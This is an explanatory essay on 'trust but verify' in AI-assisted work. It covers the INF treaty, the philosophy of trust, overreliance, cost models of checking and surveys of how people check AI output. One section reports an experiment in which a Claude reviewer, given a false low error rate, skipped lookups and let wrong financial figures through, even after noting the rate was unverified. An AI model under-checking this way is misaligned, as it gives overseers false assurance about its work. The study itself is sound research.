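# Trust but verify in AI-assisted work: what cheap AI checking does to people's checking habits

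## What does "trust but verify" ask of someone who works with AI?

"Trust but verify" is common advice for people who use AI at work. It means that someone who asks a chatbot for a summary, a spreadsheet formula or a contract clause may use the result, but should check it first. Most of these systems are large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it, and they write fluent, confident prose whether or not the content is right. They can also help with checking, by looking for mistakes in a budget or comparing a report with its source documents in a few minutes and for very little money. That should make the advice easier to follow. Whether people do check more, and whether they catch more mistakes when they do, depends partly on how they interpret the advice.

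### The phrase and the treaty

"Trust but verify" translates a rhyming Russian proverb, *doveryai, no proveryai*. Soviet officials applied it to managing staff long before anyone applied it to missiles. In February 1938, the editors of *Pravda*, the Communist Party's newspaper, urged party members to trust people and supervise them at the same time. Suzanne Massie, an American writer on Russia, met President Ronald Reagan repeatedly in the 1980s. In *Reagan's Evolving Views on Russia and Their Relevance to Today* (2008), she recalled telling him over lunch, shortly before the 1986 Reykjavik summit, that Russians always talked in proverbs, and teaching him this one in both languages.

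The best-known use of the maxim came on 8 December 1987, when Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Reagan (1987), in *Remarks on Signing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, quoted it in rough Russian, and Gorbachev answered, "You repeat that at every meeting." Reagan said he liked it and immediately turned to the inspection teams, some of which would live on the other side's territory.

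To verify the treaty, the two governments exchanged detailed data about their forces, and inspectors established a baseline in 1988, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017). The treaty then allowed up to 20 short-notice inspections a year at listed sites for three years, 15 a year for the next five, and 10 a year for the five after that. According to the Federation of American Scientists, up to 30 inspectors also lived outside the gates of a former missile plant in each country, at Magna in Utah and Votkinsk in Russia, and checked the vehicles that came out.

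Inspections were selective. The quotas allowed a total of 185 surprise visits in thirteen years, all to places where a violation would have mattered. Inspectors examined vehicles and missile sites instead of relying on the other government's assurances. Both sides had agreed to the visits beforehand, so being inspected was no insult. The inspections ended in 2001. The treaty collapsed in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of deploying a forbidden cruise missile, which Russia denies. It is unclear whether continued inspections would have settled that dispute.

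### Does checking mean not trusting?

Taken at face value, the slogan calls for two things that interfere with each other. The philosopher Annette Baier compared trust to a fragile plant that may not survive an inspection of its roots. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives an example in which A trusts B to drive straight home from work, then secretly follows B's car the whole way to make sure. By then, A no longer seems to trust B. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, beyond a certain threshold, the more one monitors, the less one trusts.

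We can resolve this by distinguishing trust, reliance and verification, which people confuse in ordinary speech. Trust is an attitude, roughly confidence that someone will do what they are counted on to do. Most philosophers add that trusting someone leaves a person open to betrayal, whereas a broken alarm clock can only disappoint. Reliance is acting on something, whatever one feels about its source. The philosopher Richard Holton says that to rely on an event is to plan around its happening, which a person can do while doubting that it will. Verification is getting evidence, beyond the word of whoever produced a claim or piece of work, on whether it is right. These can occur in any combination. An accountant may trust a colleague's totals and still add them up again because the auditors require it. A manager with no faith in a sales forecast may rely on it anyway because the board meets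 in an hour.

The puzzle is much less serious with a machine. Karen Jones, another philosopher of trust, held that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, though she allowed for artificial agents. Whether or not a chatbot qualifies, re-checking its sums doesn't damage a friendship. The philosophical point that trust is usually trust to do a particular thing still applies. A person can reasonably trust a model to turn a list into a table but not to supply a page reference.

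Checking also doesn't have to express suspicion. According to PERITIA's *Watch Dan Sperber on Trust versus Argument*, a summary of a lecture by the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber, being vigilant means adjusting one's trust in a source and in what it communicates, which is different from distrusting it. Sperber and colleagues (2010) noted that whether vigilance about other people's competence is worth having depends on how much effort it takes and how reliable it is. AI has plainly reduced the effort that some kinds of vigilance take, but whether they are reliable is a separate question.

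Read this way, "trust" means using the tool by default, and "verify" concerns which claims to check and how hard. People sometimes confuse the two. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) asked 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, how they dealt with hallucinations, meaning plausible but false output from a language model. One participant reported trusting the information "100%" where a mistake would be harmless and "70-80%" where it had to be correct. Taken literally, that is odd, because higher stakes don't make an answer less likely to be right. A sensible person does want more evidence before acting when the stakes are higher, so the participant's practice was probably fine if it meant trusting the tool the same amount and verifying more.

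### Why nobody can check everything

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) began with things he believed without holding the evidence himself, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of its carburettor. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. He argued that people instead have good reason to believe that somebody else has good reasons. A patient has grounds for thinking that the doctor has done the inquiry, and Hardwig considered that enough to make the patient's belief rational.

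Experts are in the same position. Hardwig's main example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. Making and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, collecting the data took perhaps another 50, and one of the five groups that analysed the results spent some 60 more. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the article. Hardwig observed that scientists do not repeat one another's experiments unless the experiment is important and something about it seems fishy.

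Checking what is important or looks fishy is a decent first rule for office work too, but fishiness is a less reliable sign with AI than it was for Hardwig's physicists. MIDAS's *Checking AI Output*, a guide for researchers, warns that a hallucinated citation looks exactly like a real one. A colleague who is out of their depth will often hesitate, but a model may write just as confidently when it is wrong. The choice of what to check should therefore depend more on importance and on whatever one knows about the error rate (the share of similar drafts or answers that contain a defect that matters). For a literature review written with AI help, MIDAS recommends verifying the 20 to 30 percent of citations that support the core argument and spot-checking the rest. The percentages are a rule of thumb, not based on measurements, but the approach is similar to the INF quotas.

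Hardwig also argued that a layperson should generally defer to experts, and that a patient who reads up a little and then makes his own diagnosis will do worse than one who follows the doctor's advice. If so, some checking by non-experts makes things worse, which conflicts with "trust but verify." I think there are two replies. First, his argument assumes an expert who has carried out the inquiry, and a fluent AI answer doesn't show that the model has done this. It may have worked from the source, or it may have produced a likely-sounding sentence about it. Second, people can do a lot of useful checking without expert judgment, such as finding out whether a medical study exists even if they couldn't evaluate it.

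### Relying too much and too little

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes misuse, when people rely on automation inappropriately, from disuse, when they reject what it can do. For AI advice, the usual terms are now overreliance and underreliance.

- *Overreliance* is accepting an AI output that is wrong. A clerk sends out an AI-drafted contract with the client's old address in it.
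- *Underreliance* is rejecting an AI output that is right. An analyst discards a correct forecast and spends the afternoon making a worse one by hand.
- *Calibrated trust* is trust that matches how often the source is right on this kind of task. A paralegal lets the AI put exhibits in date order, which it does well, and looks up every case it cites.
- *Automation bias* is following a machine's advice in place of one's own search for evidence. The expenses tool marks a claim as compliant, so the approver never opens the receipt.
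- *Automation complacency* is watching a machine less closely because it has usually worked. After fifty clean sets of AI-written minutes, nobody reads the fifty-first before it goes out.

Calibrated trust means that a person's expectations of a system match its track record over many outputs, whereas overreliance and underreliance describe what someone did with one output. *The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019), on automated driving, describes calibrated trust as trust that corresponds exactly to a system's capabilities and actual performance. Such trust is good to have, but it does not stop mistakes getting through. Suppose an AI assigns the right accounting code to 95 invoices in every 100, and a bookkeeper who knows this accepts a batch of 100 unchecked. Her trust is perfectly calibrated, and she can expect about five wrong codes in the ledger. These are escaped errors, meaning errors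 still present after whatever checking took place, when someone uses the work. She has to verify the codes to find out which ones are wrong.

### Checking the AI, and checking with the AI

In all these examples, a person checks, or fails to check, what an AI produced. People also use AI to check other things, such as a claim in a news article, their own draft, a colleague's spreadsheet, or another AI's output. The same terms apply, but the mistakes look different. It is overreliance if a reviewer "corrects" a sound spreadsheet because the AI reported an error, or assumes a faulty one is sound because the AI reported none. Dismissing a correct warning is underreliance.

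An AI's list of faults is itself AI output, so somebody may have to check it. For researchers peer-reviewing a manuscript, MIDAS recommends reading it and writing down a first assessment before opening the AI tool, then leaving out any AI criticism they do not find persuasive.

Baier's comparison of trust to a fragile plant also applies when the work being checked is a colleague's. Running everything a co-worker writes through an AI reviewer without telling them is a lot like following the driver home. A possible remedy, taken from the treaty, is to make the inspections known, agreed and mutual.

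### Four checks on one memo

A hypothetical memo shows what different kinds of check can find. An analyst in a personnel department asks an AI for a page on staff turnover in the support team. The draft includes a figure (27 people left last year), a formula (the number of leavers divided by the 1 January headcount of 150, giving turnover of 18%), and a citation of a journal article as showing that exit interviews cut turnover by a quarter.

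She can check each item against its source. For the figure, she can count the leavers in the personnel records, though the count will miss any resignation that somebody forgot to enter. For the citation, she can find the article and read it. That exposes an invented reference, and also what MIDAS calls summary drift, where the AI has the right paper but makes its findings sound more conclusive than they are. It does not tell her whether the study was any good. For the formula, she can look in the company handbook, where she finds an error in the AI's work because the company divides by *average* headcount. The team grew steadily from 150 to 210 over the year, so the average was 180 and turnover was 15%.

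Repeating the memo's calculation would not have caught that error, because 27 divided by 150 does give 0.18. A better test is to try the formula on an earlier year for which the company has published its rate, provided headcount changed that year, since otherwise both versions of the formula give the same answer. Arithmetic can also partly check the figure of 27. If the team hired 87 people, then 150 plus 87 minus 27 makes 210, so the 27 is at least consistent with the other numbers. A mechanical test does little for the citation, since looking up the article's identifier can show that the article exists but not what its findings are.

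Her own knowledge is the quickest check, but also the least consistent. If she remembers only a dozen farewell parties, 27 will look high. After some years in the job, she may know that average headcount is the usual denominator, and she may wonder how interviewing people who have already resigned could cut turnover by a quarter. A new recruit might notice none of this. Even long experience won't reliably tell her whether a plausible article title is real.

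Or she can get an AI second opinion by asking the same model or another one whether the memo is right. The accuracy of these opinions varies a good deal with the task. No model can check how many people left without the personnel records, but it might well question the denominator, and it might call the citation doubtful. MIDAS recommends a fresh session, so that the model is not anchored to its previous answer, and treats disagreement between models as a reason to investigate. Agreement does not replace going to the source. It adds only modest confidence, partly because of correlated errors, where two checkers are wrong on the same items more often than they would be by chance. Models trained on much of the same text may share a mistaken idea about exit interviews.

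Hardwig described the same difficulty with human experts. A patient who asks other physicians about a cardiologist still depends on experts, though in a more extended and refined way, and a chain of authorities has to end with someone who holds the evidence. If neither model has opened the article, no one in the analyst's chain holds the evidence. But if the second model finds the article and returns the sentence with the result and its page number, she can look at that page herself in half a minute. She then has independent evidence, meaning evidence that would not share the error she is looking for, sooner than if she had worked alone.

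## When does cheaper checking lead people to check more?

The analyst with the turnover memo could confirm her citation in half a minute because a model had found the page for her. Some people expect savings like this to make checking more common and work more accurate. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI has cut the cost of a check.
2. People check more when a check costs them less.
3. The cheap checks find enough of the errors that matter.
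4. People who expect others to check their work take more care over it.

If all four are true, fewer errors get through, because readers catch more of them and writers make fewer. But any one of the four could be false while the others are true. People might like an easy check that is bad at finding errors, or ignore a good one because it is dull to run.

### How cheap is a check?

In *Fact Checking in the Age of AI*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that AI could let everyone check facts by "collapsing the cost of the fact-check". It says news organisations could verify only a fraction of public statements because people had to check them by hand, whereas readers may soon have personal agents that check claims as they read. The institute concedes that models hallucinate, that breaking news often has no authoritative source to check against, and that opinions, such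 as who the best US president was, can't be fact-checked.

*Design Sketches* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates what AI checking could cost. One proposal is to attach short AI-written notes to misleading content anywhere on the internet, showing only notes that a broad range of readers would find helpful. Forethought guesses that an average tweet would take about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models produce and providers charge for), including deciding whether it needs a note. With a high-quality model, this would cost between $0.01 and $0.10 per tweet. The token count is very rough (Forethought thinks 100 is probably too low and 10,000 probably too high), but even a dollar would be trivial for a tweet with thousands of readers.

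Checking everything one person reads would cost much more. At 30 pages an hour and 20 sentences a page, a person reads 600 sentences an hour. If the software calls a model five times per sentence and uses 1,000 tokens per call, checking an hour's reading takes 3 million tokens. Forethought estimated that this would cost $1 or more, and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars, which it considered too expensive for most people but worthwhile for important documents. Its larger hope is the fourth premise, that people will be more honest once others can easily catch them out.

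For office work, the price of the model is rarely the main cost. If an employee's time costs $60 an hour, ten cents buys six seconds of it, but reading the AI's objections, working out which are right and fixing the draft takes minutes. The first premise is therefore most likely to hold for checks where AI saves the employee that time, for instance by finding the right page of a long document. A list of doubts that somebody still has to investigate saves much less time.

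### AI makes drafts cheaper too

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue instead, in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, that AI makes work cheaper to produce faster than it makes work cheaper to check. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) In their economic model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result depends on how long it takes to find out whether the result is right, how experienced the checker is, and what the checker's time costs. A compiler reveals a programming error in milliseconds, whereas a bad venture capital investment may take years to show. Experienced checkers need less time, but they may charge so much more for it that the check costs more overall.

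Catalini and colleagues expect a widening gap between the work machines can do cheaply and the work people can afford to verify. Firms would then have a reason to use work that nobody has checked. In Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, an article for MIT's business school, Catalini likened the result to technical debt, the shortcuts in software that somebody has to fix later. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* (2026) describes a similar imbalance in research. An author structures an argument once, but every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it.

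This can happen even when checks take less time. Say a consultant used to write two reports a week and spent an hour checking each. With AI she drafts 20 a week and can check each in 12 minutes. Checking them all would take four hours. If she still has only two hours for checking, she checks ten reports, five times as many as before, and the other ten go out unchecked. Whether she "checks more" depends on whether we count the number of checks or the share of reports checked, which has fallen from all to half.

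The rival claim that verification will stay costly is also partly true by definition. Catalini and colleagues classify a check that a machine can measure, such as a software test, as production rather than verification, so any check that AI makes cheap and automatic no longer counts as verification. Their claim is still informative about the remaining checks, since no tool can reveal the results of a five-year investment early. But I find their reasons for expecting expensive checks much weaker where the evidence already exists, as it does for a figure in a company filing. They list AI that helps people verify among the remedies, but warn that using AI alone to verify AI gives false confidence because the errors are correlated.

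### Do people respond to the cost of checking?

The second premise, that people check more when checking takes less effort, resembles the ordinary rule that people buy more of something when its price falls. Many researchers in the early 2020s were more pessimistic, because experiments kept finding that people accepted wrong AI advice and that showing them the AI's reasons didn't help. This looked like a fixed bias. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues proposed that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain by it. If so, earlier explanations failed because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task.

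They tested this with mazes, in five studies with 731 participants in total. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested which one was real. The AI was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, and others also saw the AI's route, either drawn on the maze or written out as a list of moves ("left, up, right"). Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

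People can check a drawn route by following the line and looking for a wall. The drawn route made no clear difference in small or medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in the largest ones (50 squares by 50), which took real effort to solve unaided. The written list gives the same route but takes far more work to follow, and participants who got it did no better than those with no route. In another version, the part of the route beyond the wall turned blue. None of the participants accepted a wrong answer with this version, but only 15 people saw it. In a study with 114 people, overreliance was also lower when a correct answer earned a $0.50 bonus than when it earned $0.01.

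This is good evidence that overreliance responds to effort and reward. It is less direct evidence about checking, because Vasconcelos and colleagues measured how often people accepted wrong answers, not how often they looked for errors. Errors were also unusually easy to confirm in this study, since anyone can see at a glance that a route goes through a wall, and that proves the answer wrong. Few paragraphs of a market report come with evidence that is as easy to see and as conclusive.

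*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) used a task closer to office work. Participants judged facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. The researchers had made about 30% of the facts wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that a search algorithm ranked as most relevant, and a third had an AI-written explanation of the answer. The paragraphs and the explanations both saved time. People with the paragraphs judged about as accurately as people with the full article, although the full article may still be better for complex answers. People with the explanations accepted more wrong answers, but this was a tough test for AI help because the researchers had asked the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. Participants had to judge every fact, so the study doesn't show whether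 people would have chosen to check.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed experiments like these in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*. They found that features that make an answer easier to verify, such as source citations, reduced overreliance more reliably than general warnings that AI makes mistakes. Explanations could make people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Nearly every study in the review measured reliance and few measured checking directly, which weakens the evidence for the second premise.

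Studies of checking itself are less encouraging. Opening a reference with one click is about as easy as checking can get, yet *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI Systems* (2026) reports that users seldom did it. ChatGPT's users did so most, but even they hovered over references only about 22% of the time and clicked about 12% of the time. Better design may help somewhat. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) describes a citation that readers expand in steps, first to an excerpt and then to the evidence behind it. In a lab study, participants who used it wrote substantially better revisions of AI claims, with about as much effort as people who questioned the papers through a chatbot.

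Some aids that make checking easier lead people to check less. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could open the links in an answer or search the web before deciding whether to accept it. One group also saw a diagram that broke the answer into supporting and opposing arguments, each with the model's estimate of its own uncertainty. That group opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people without the diagram, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. Accuracy was about 65% with or without the diagram. One participant who saw the diagram said there was no need to verify because the tool had summarised all the key information.

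I think these results differ because the aids give people different kinds of information. A retrieved paragraph comes from the source, so it is independent evidence. The uncertainty diagram came from the model that wrote the answer, and people seem to have used it as a substitute for the source. Two other displays, a single uncertainty score for the whole answer and highlighting of uncertain words, did not significantly reduce link-opening or searching. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) gives a theoretical version of the problem. When AI advice arrives before people gather their own information, and that information takes effort or money to gather, the advice changes how much they gather, and the final decision can be worse than without it.

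The evidence about stakes is also mixed. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), the high-stakes group relied on wrong AI advice more than the low-stakes group did, the opposite of the result in the maze study. *Raising the Stakes* had only 52 participants and found a fairly small effect, so I wouldn't put much weight on it, but it is a reason not to assume that people automatically check what matters most. When asked, a quarter of the participants in the study by Ryser and colleagues did describe checking according to the likely consequences of an error. One said they were more likely to verify when a mistake would matter more, when they knew less about the subject, and when the answer looked more illogical.

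### How much checking is worthwhile?

Experiments show how people respond to cheaper checks, but working out how they *should* respond requires a model of the effort a check takes and what it saves. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), by an independent researcher, adapts one from the wartime theory of searching for ships and submarines. The title refers to an efficiency engineer who shaved with two razors to save 44 seconds, then lost two minutes bandaging his throat.

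The model needs four quantities:

- *q* is the error rate of the drafts. The model allows at most one error per draft.
- *k* is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there.
- *R* is the number of minutes it takes to repair an error once somebody has found it.
- *c* is the cost of an escaped error in minutes of later work, whoever has to do it.

Checking has diminishing returns. After *V* minutes, the chance of having found an error, if there is one, is 1 − e^(−*V*/*k*). If *k* is 5 minutes, the chance is 63% after five minutes, 86% after ten and 95% after fifteen. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), whose model is the most similar to Lijo's, gives a practical reason for such diminishing returns. The first minutes of a check catch the obvious errors, and deeper checking takes more work, such as redoing a calculation or consulting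 an expert.

Finding an error saves *c* − *R* minutes, because the checker pays for the repair and avoids the later damage. At the start of a check, each minute has a chance of about *q*/*k* of finding an error, so it saves *q*(*c* − *R*)/*k* minutes on average. It is worth spending only if that comes to more than one minute, which means that *q* has to be above a threshold:

*q*₀ = *k* / (*c* − *R*)

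As the check goes on, fewer drafts still contain an undiscovered error, and each further minute is worth less. The share of drafts with an undiscovered error after *V* minutes is *q* × e^(−*V*/*k*). The checker should stop when this share has fallen to *q*₀, since another minute would then cost more than it saves. Solving for *V* gives the best checking time, where ln is the natural logarithm:

*V* = *k* ln(*q*/*q*₀)

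Escaped errors therefore equal *q*₀ if the draft was worth checking and *q* if it wasn't, which is always the smaller of the two. Oddly, a more accurate AI at first shortens the check without reducing escaped errors. Escaped errors fall only once the AI is so accurate that drafts are no longer worth checking. Cheaper checks lower *q*₀ itself, so they reduce escaped errors wherever checking is worthwhile.

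Suppose an error takes 10 minutes to repair if a check catches it and 600 minutes if it escapes. A slow check takes 5 minutes on average to find an error, and an AI-assisted check takes 1 minute. The threshold is then 5/590, or 0.85%, for the slow check and 1/590, or 0.17%, for the AI-assisted one.

| Error rate of drafts | Best slow check (*k* = 5) | Escaped errors | Best cheap check (*k* = 1) | Escaped errors |
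| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% | 4.1 minutes | 0.17% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% | 1.8 minutes | 0.17% |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% | 1.1 minutes | 0.17% |
| 0.1% | none | 0.1% | none | 0.1% |

When drafts are wrong 10% of the time, the AI check takes a third as long as the slow one and misses a fifth as many errors. At 1%, it is worth checking for longer than before, because people now find more errors per minute. At 0.5%, only the AI check is worth making, so drafts that were not worth checking before now are. A manager who only timed the staff could therefore see less checking in one department and more in another, although both had responded sensibly to the same tool.

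Quick checks save little time on drafts that people previously left unchecked. At an error rate of 10%, switching from the slow check to the quick one cuts the expected time lost to checking, repairs and later damage from 18.3 minutes per draft to 6.1. At 0.5%, using the quick check instead of not checking cuts it only from 3 minutes to 2.1. A little friction can cancel that saving of about 52 seconds. Uploading the draft to another program might take a minute. Or the AI might raise a false alarm on one draft in ten, each of which takes nine minutes to dismiss, for an average of 54 seconds per draft. Lijo's model leaves out false alarms, which hardly matter for drafts that are often wrong but could easily explain why sensible people ignore a quick check on work that is nearly always right.

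How much people check also depends on who has to fix the mistakes. In the model, the checker counts all 600 minutes of damage, but in many offices somebody else does most of the fixing. Suppose the checker cares about only 60 of those minutes. The slow check's threshold rises to 5/50, or 10%, so at an error rate of 10% it isn't worth starting, and every error gets through. With the quick check, the threshold is 2%, and the same person spends 1.6 minutes checking and lets 2% through. Quick checks may therefore make the most difference where people have little reason to check, provided that the check takes almost no effort to start.

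### When the cheap check misses some errors

So far the cheap check can find any error, given enough time. Real AI checks have blind spots, and the third premise depends on how large they are. The following extension of Lijo's model is this reference's own, though it uses Lijo's cost function. Let *a* be the share of errors that the checker is able to find at all. However long the check lasts, a share 1 − *a* of the errors stays in. The best checking time becomes *k* ln(*aq*/*q*₀), provided that *aq* is above *q*₀, and escaped errors become:

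*q*(1 − *a*) + *q*₀

Suppose an AI check can find at most 70% of errors, with *k* = 1 and an error rate of 10%. The best length for the check is then 3.7 minutes. Escaped errors come to about 3.2%, made up of 3% that the AI can never find and 0.17% that it could have found. The slow check lets through only about a quarter as many. Counting everything, including escaped errors, the total is 23.4 minutes per draft with the AI check and 18.3 with the slow one, although the AI check looks more than eight minutes faster on the clock.

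With these numbers, using the AI alone would cost less in total than the slow check only if the AI found more than about 79% of errors. To let through as few errors as the slow check does, it would need to find about 93%. The requirement depends heavily on the stakes and the error rate. At an error rate of 0.5%, where the slow check isn't worth making, even the checker that finds 70% of errors is slightly better than not checking.

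The AI check is more useful as a first pass, with every draft then getting a slow check. The best plan is about 2.2 minutes with the AI, which leaves errors in 3.75% of drafts, followed by 7.4 minutes of slow checking. Escaped errors stay at 0.85%, and the total time spent checking and lost to escaped errors falls from 18.3 minutes to 15.7. This assumes that the person finds the errors the AI missed as easily as any others. If the AI removes the easy errors and leaves the subtle ones, the saving will be smaller.

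Even so, the plan works only if the person still makes the slow check. After a thorough AI check, about 3% of drafts are still wrong, but someone who believes the AI can find any error will think only 0.17% are. That lower figure is below the slow check's threshold, so skipping the slow check looks reasonable to them. In this way, cheap checking can lead people to check less and let more errors through, even when each of them is trying to minimise the total cost.

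### Why over-trust looks efficient

People decide how long to check from the error rate they *believe*, so if they think drafts are more reliable than they are, they stop too early. In Lijo's example, drafts are wrong 10% of the time, but the checker believes the rate is 1%. With the slow check, the checker spends 0.8 minutes checking instead of 12.3. Finding fewer errors also saves a little repair time, so the job is about 12 minutes shorter. But 8.5% of drafts go out wrong instead of 0.85%, and once we count the damage in minutes too, the total is 33.5 minutes higher.

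In general, someone who believes the error rate is *m* times lower than it is loses *k*(*m* − 1 − ln *m*) minutes per draft, as long as they still do some checking. The loss is proportional to *k*, so quicker checks reduce the time lost to misplaced trust. With *k* = 1, the same tenfold mistake loses 6.7 minutes instead of 33.5. Trusting too little also loses less time than trusting too much by the same factor. With the slow check, a person who believes the error rate is ten times higher than it is loses only about 7 minutes.

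Over-trusting AI saves time immediately, usually for the person doing it, but the damage comes later and often affects somebody else. A firm that rewards employees for speed may therefore reward the ones who check too little.

The exact formulas depend on the assumption about diminishing returns, and they change if, for example, the first minutes of a check find very little. But Lijo proves that a lower believed error rate never makes the best check longer, however the chance of finding an error grows with time. Over-trust can shorten the job or leave its length unchanged, but it never reduces escaped errors. The harder practical problem is knowing the error rate, since at these stakes it takes hundreds of clean audits to justify not checking.

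### An experiment with AI reviewers

Lijo tested some of this on AI reviewers, in an experiment with 540 sessions. One Claude model drafted short financial briefs, each with nine figures: the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies. Lijo planted a single wrong figure in some of the drafts, such as a number from an earlier period or one with two digits swapped. Another Claude model reviewed the drafts and could look up lines in the companies' filings. Lijo told it to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each error it let through as ten hours. Checking all nine figures would take 27 minutes, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong.

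When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, as the model predicts. But in 96% of reviews it looked up either none or all of the nine figures. At a stated error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three out of four reviews, and at 10% or higher it always checked everything. Partial checks would have helped, since a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

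Lijo then gave the reviewer 40 drafts, of which 30% were wrong, and told it that the error rate was 3%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews. Wrong figures passed in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. Under the time values Lijo had set, the false rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief and caused 135 minutes of damage. The reviewer corrected every error that its lookups exposed, so wrong figures passed only because it hadn't looked up the lines that would have exposed them. A warning to treat the stated error rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

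The experiment used one reviewer model, with the costs written into its instructions. We can learn little about how a tired person would behave from a model doing the arithmetic it was given. That model doesn't represent AI models in general either. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), models had to decide whether to pay for a test of a collaborator's reliability. One Claude Sonnet model bought a test in 29 of the 32 scenarios where the best choice was not to test.

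## Do people check what AI tells them?

Lijo's experiment logged every figure the AI reviewer looked up. People rarely leave such a record when they read a chatbot's answer, so most of the evidence about their checking comes from asking them. Most say they check at least sometimes. But when researchers recorded people's browsing, they found that many checked every answer and many others checked none, with no measurable difference in checking between right and wrong answers.

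### What people say

In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025, with a sample that matched the census on age, gender, race, region and income. The researchers work for Google or the Ad Council Research Institute. They asked people to say in their own words whether they check AI results and, if so, why and how. Of the 890 people who gave usable answers, 75% said they check at least sometimes and 24% said they rarely or never do. Only 13% said they always check. Another 28% gave a general yes, which could mean anything from rereading the answer to finding the original source.

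In a quarter of the answers, people mentioned comparing the output with something else, usually a search engine or website, occasionally a second AI tool or a person who knew the subject. The true share may be higher, since some people who do this may not have thought to mention it.

Many people who check had seen AI make mistakes, such as citing references that didn't exist. Others said they were responsible for the result, had to follow a company policy, or didn't want to send a client something wrong. About 11% check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they already know. Kelley and colleagues point out that this rule skips any output whose errors are hard to spot.

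People who don't check gave several kinds of reason:

- Some use AI only for entertainment or for tasks where a mistake wouldn't matter.
- Some trust it, in one case because it "has access to the entire internet". A few had checked at first and stopped after a run of good answers.
- Some said checking takes too long. They use AI to be quick, and a check is an extra step. Workers in an earlier survey by Lee and colleagues also named lack of time as an obstacle.

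Faster checks should matter most to people who object to the time checking takes. One respondent wrote that having to check "seems to defeat the purpose of AI", and asked for ways to do it quickly and easily. Someone who trusts the answer because the AI has read the internet sees no need for even a quick check.

Ignorance of AI's mistakes explains little of this. In the same survey, 70% of people said AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and users and non-users gave similar answers. Respondents disliked notices saying that AI can be wrong, but responded well to ones telling them to double-check. Blanchard and colleagues cite a trial in which the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how readily medical students took its diagnostic advice. The survey results may help explain this, since most of the students probably already knew that ChatGPT can make mistakes.

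In the study by Ryser and colleagues, 38% of the 187 participants who used language models said they always verify the output, 51% selectively, and 11% never. The share who always check is about three times the share in the American survey. The difference may partly reflect who took part. Ryser and colleagues recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email, and about a quarter of the participants were students, whose teachers may well have warned them about invented references.

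Some participants who said they verify everything also said they relied on AI summaries without question. Perhaps they think of a summary as a shorter version of something they already have, rather than as new claims that could be wrong. One participant who saw the questionnaire's example of a hallucination wrote, with some alarm, that they had used ChatGPT to summarise a lot of texts.

### Why workplace surveys seem to disagree

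Surveys differ widely on how often workers check AI output. In a survey of over 400 US engineers and engineering students, nearly nine in ten said they verify AI output before relying on it, according to Allwork.Space's *86% of U.S. Engineers Use AI but Only 6% Fully Trust It* (2026). Deloitte's *AI adoption to AI adaptation* reports that only half of executives regularly verify it when making decisions. In Resume Now's *AI Oversight Gap Report*, a survey of over 1,000 employed US adults, 35% said they rarely or only occasionally review AI output before using it. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education*, from a global study with the accounting firm KPMG, reports that 66% of employees have used AI output at work without evaluating it and 56% have made mistakes at work because of AI.

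These results conflict less than they seem to. An engineer who checks nineteen outputs out of twenty can truthfully say both that she verifies AI output and that she has used some without evaluating it. The Melbourne question covers anyone who has done the latter, even once. Ryser and colleagues cite the same survey as finding that 66% of employees "rely on LLM outputs without verifying accuracy", which makes it sound like a habit. They also cite a survey by the consultancy EY in which only 27% of users in Germany verified AI content. In their own mostly German and Swiss sample, 89% said they verified it always or selectively. Many people who verify selectively would probably not say they verify regularly.

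*Workplace Trust in AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports on another survey by Resume Now, which sells an AI résumé builder. In it, 97% of workers said they rely first on human judgment, meaning their own or that of colleagues and managers. This is compatible with the finding that 35% seldom review AI output. Workers can trust their own judgment most and still paste in a paragraph they haven't read, because whom they turn to first is a separate question from what they do with a draft once the AI has written it.

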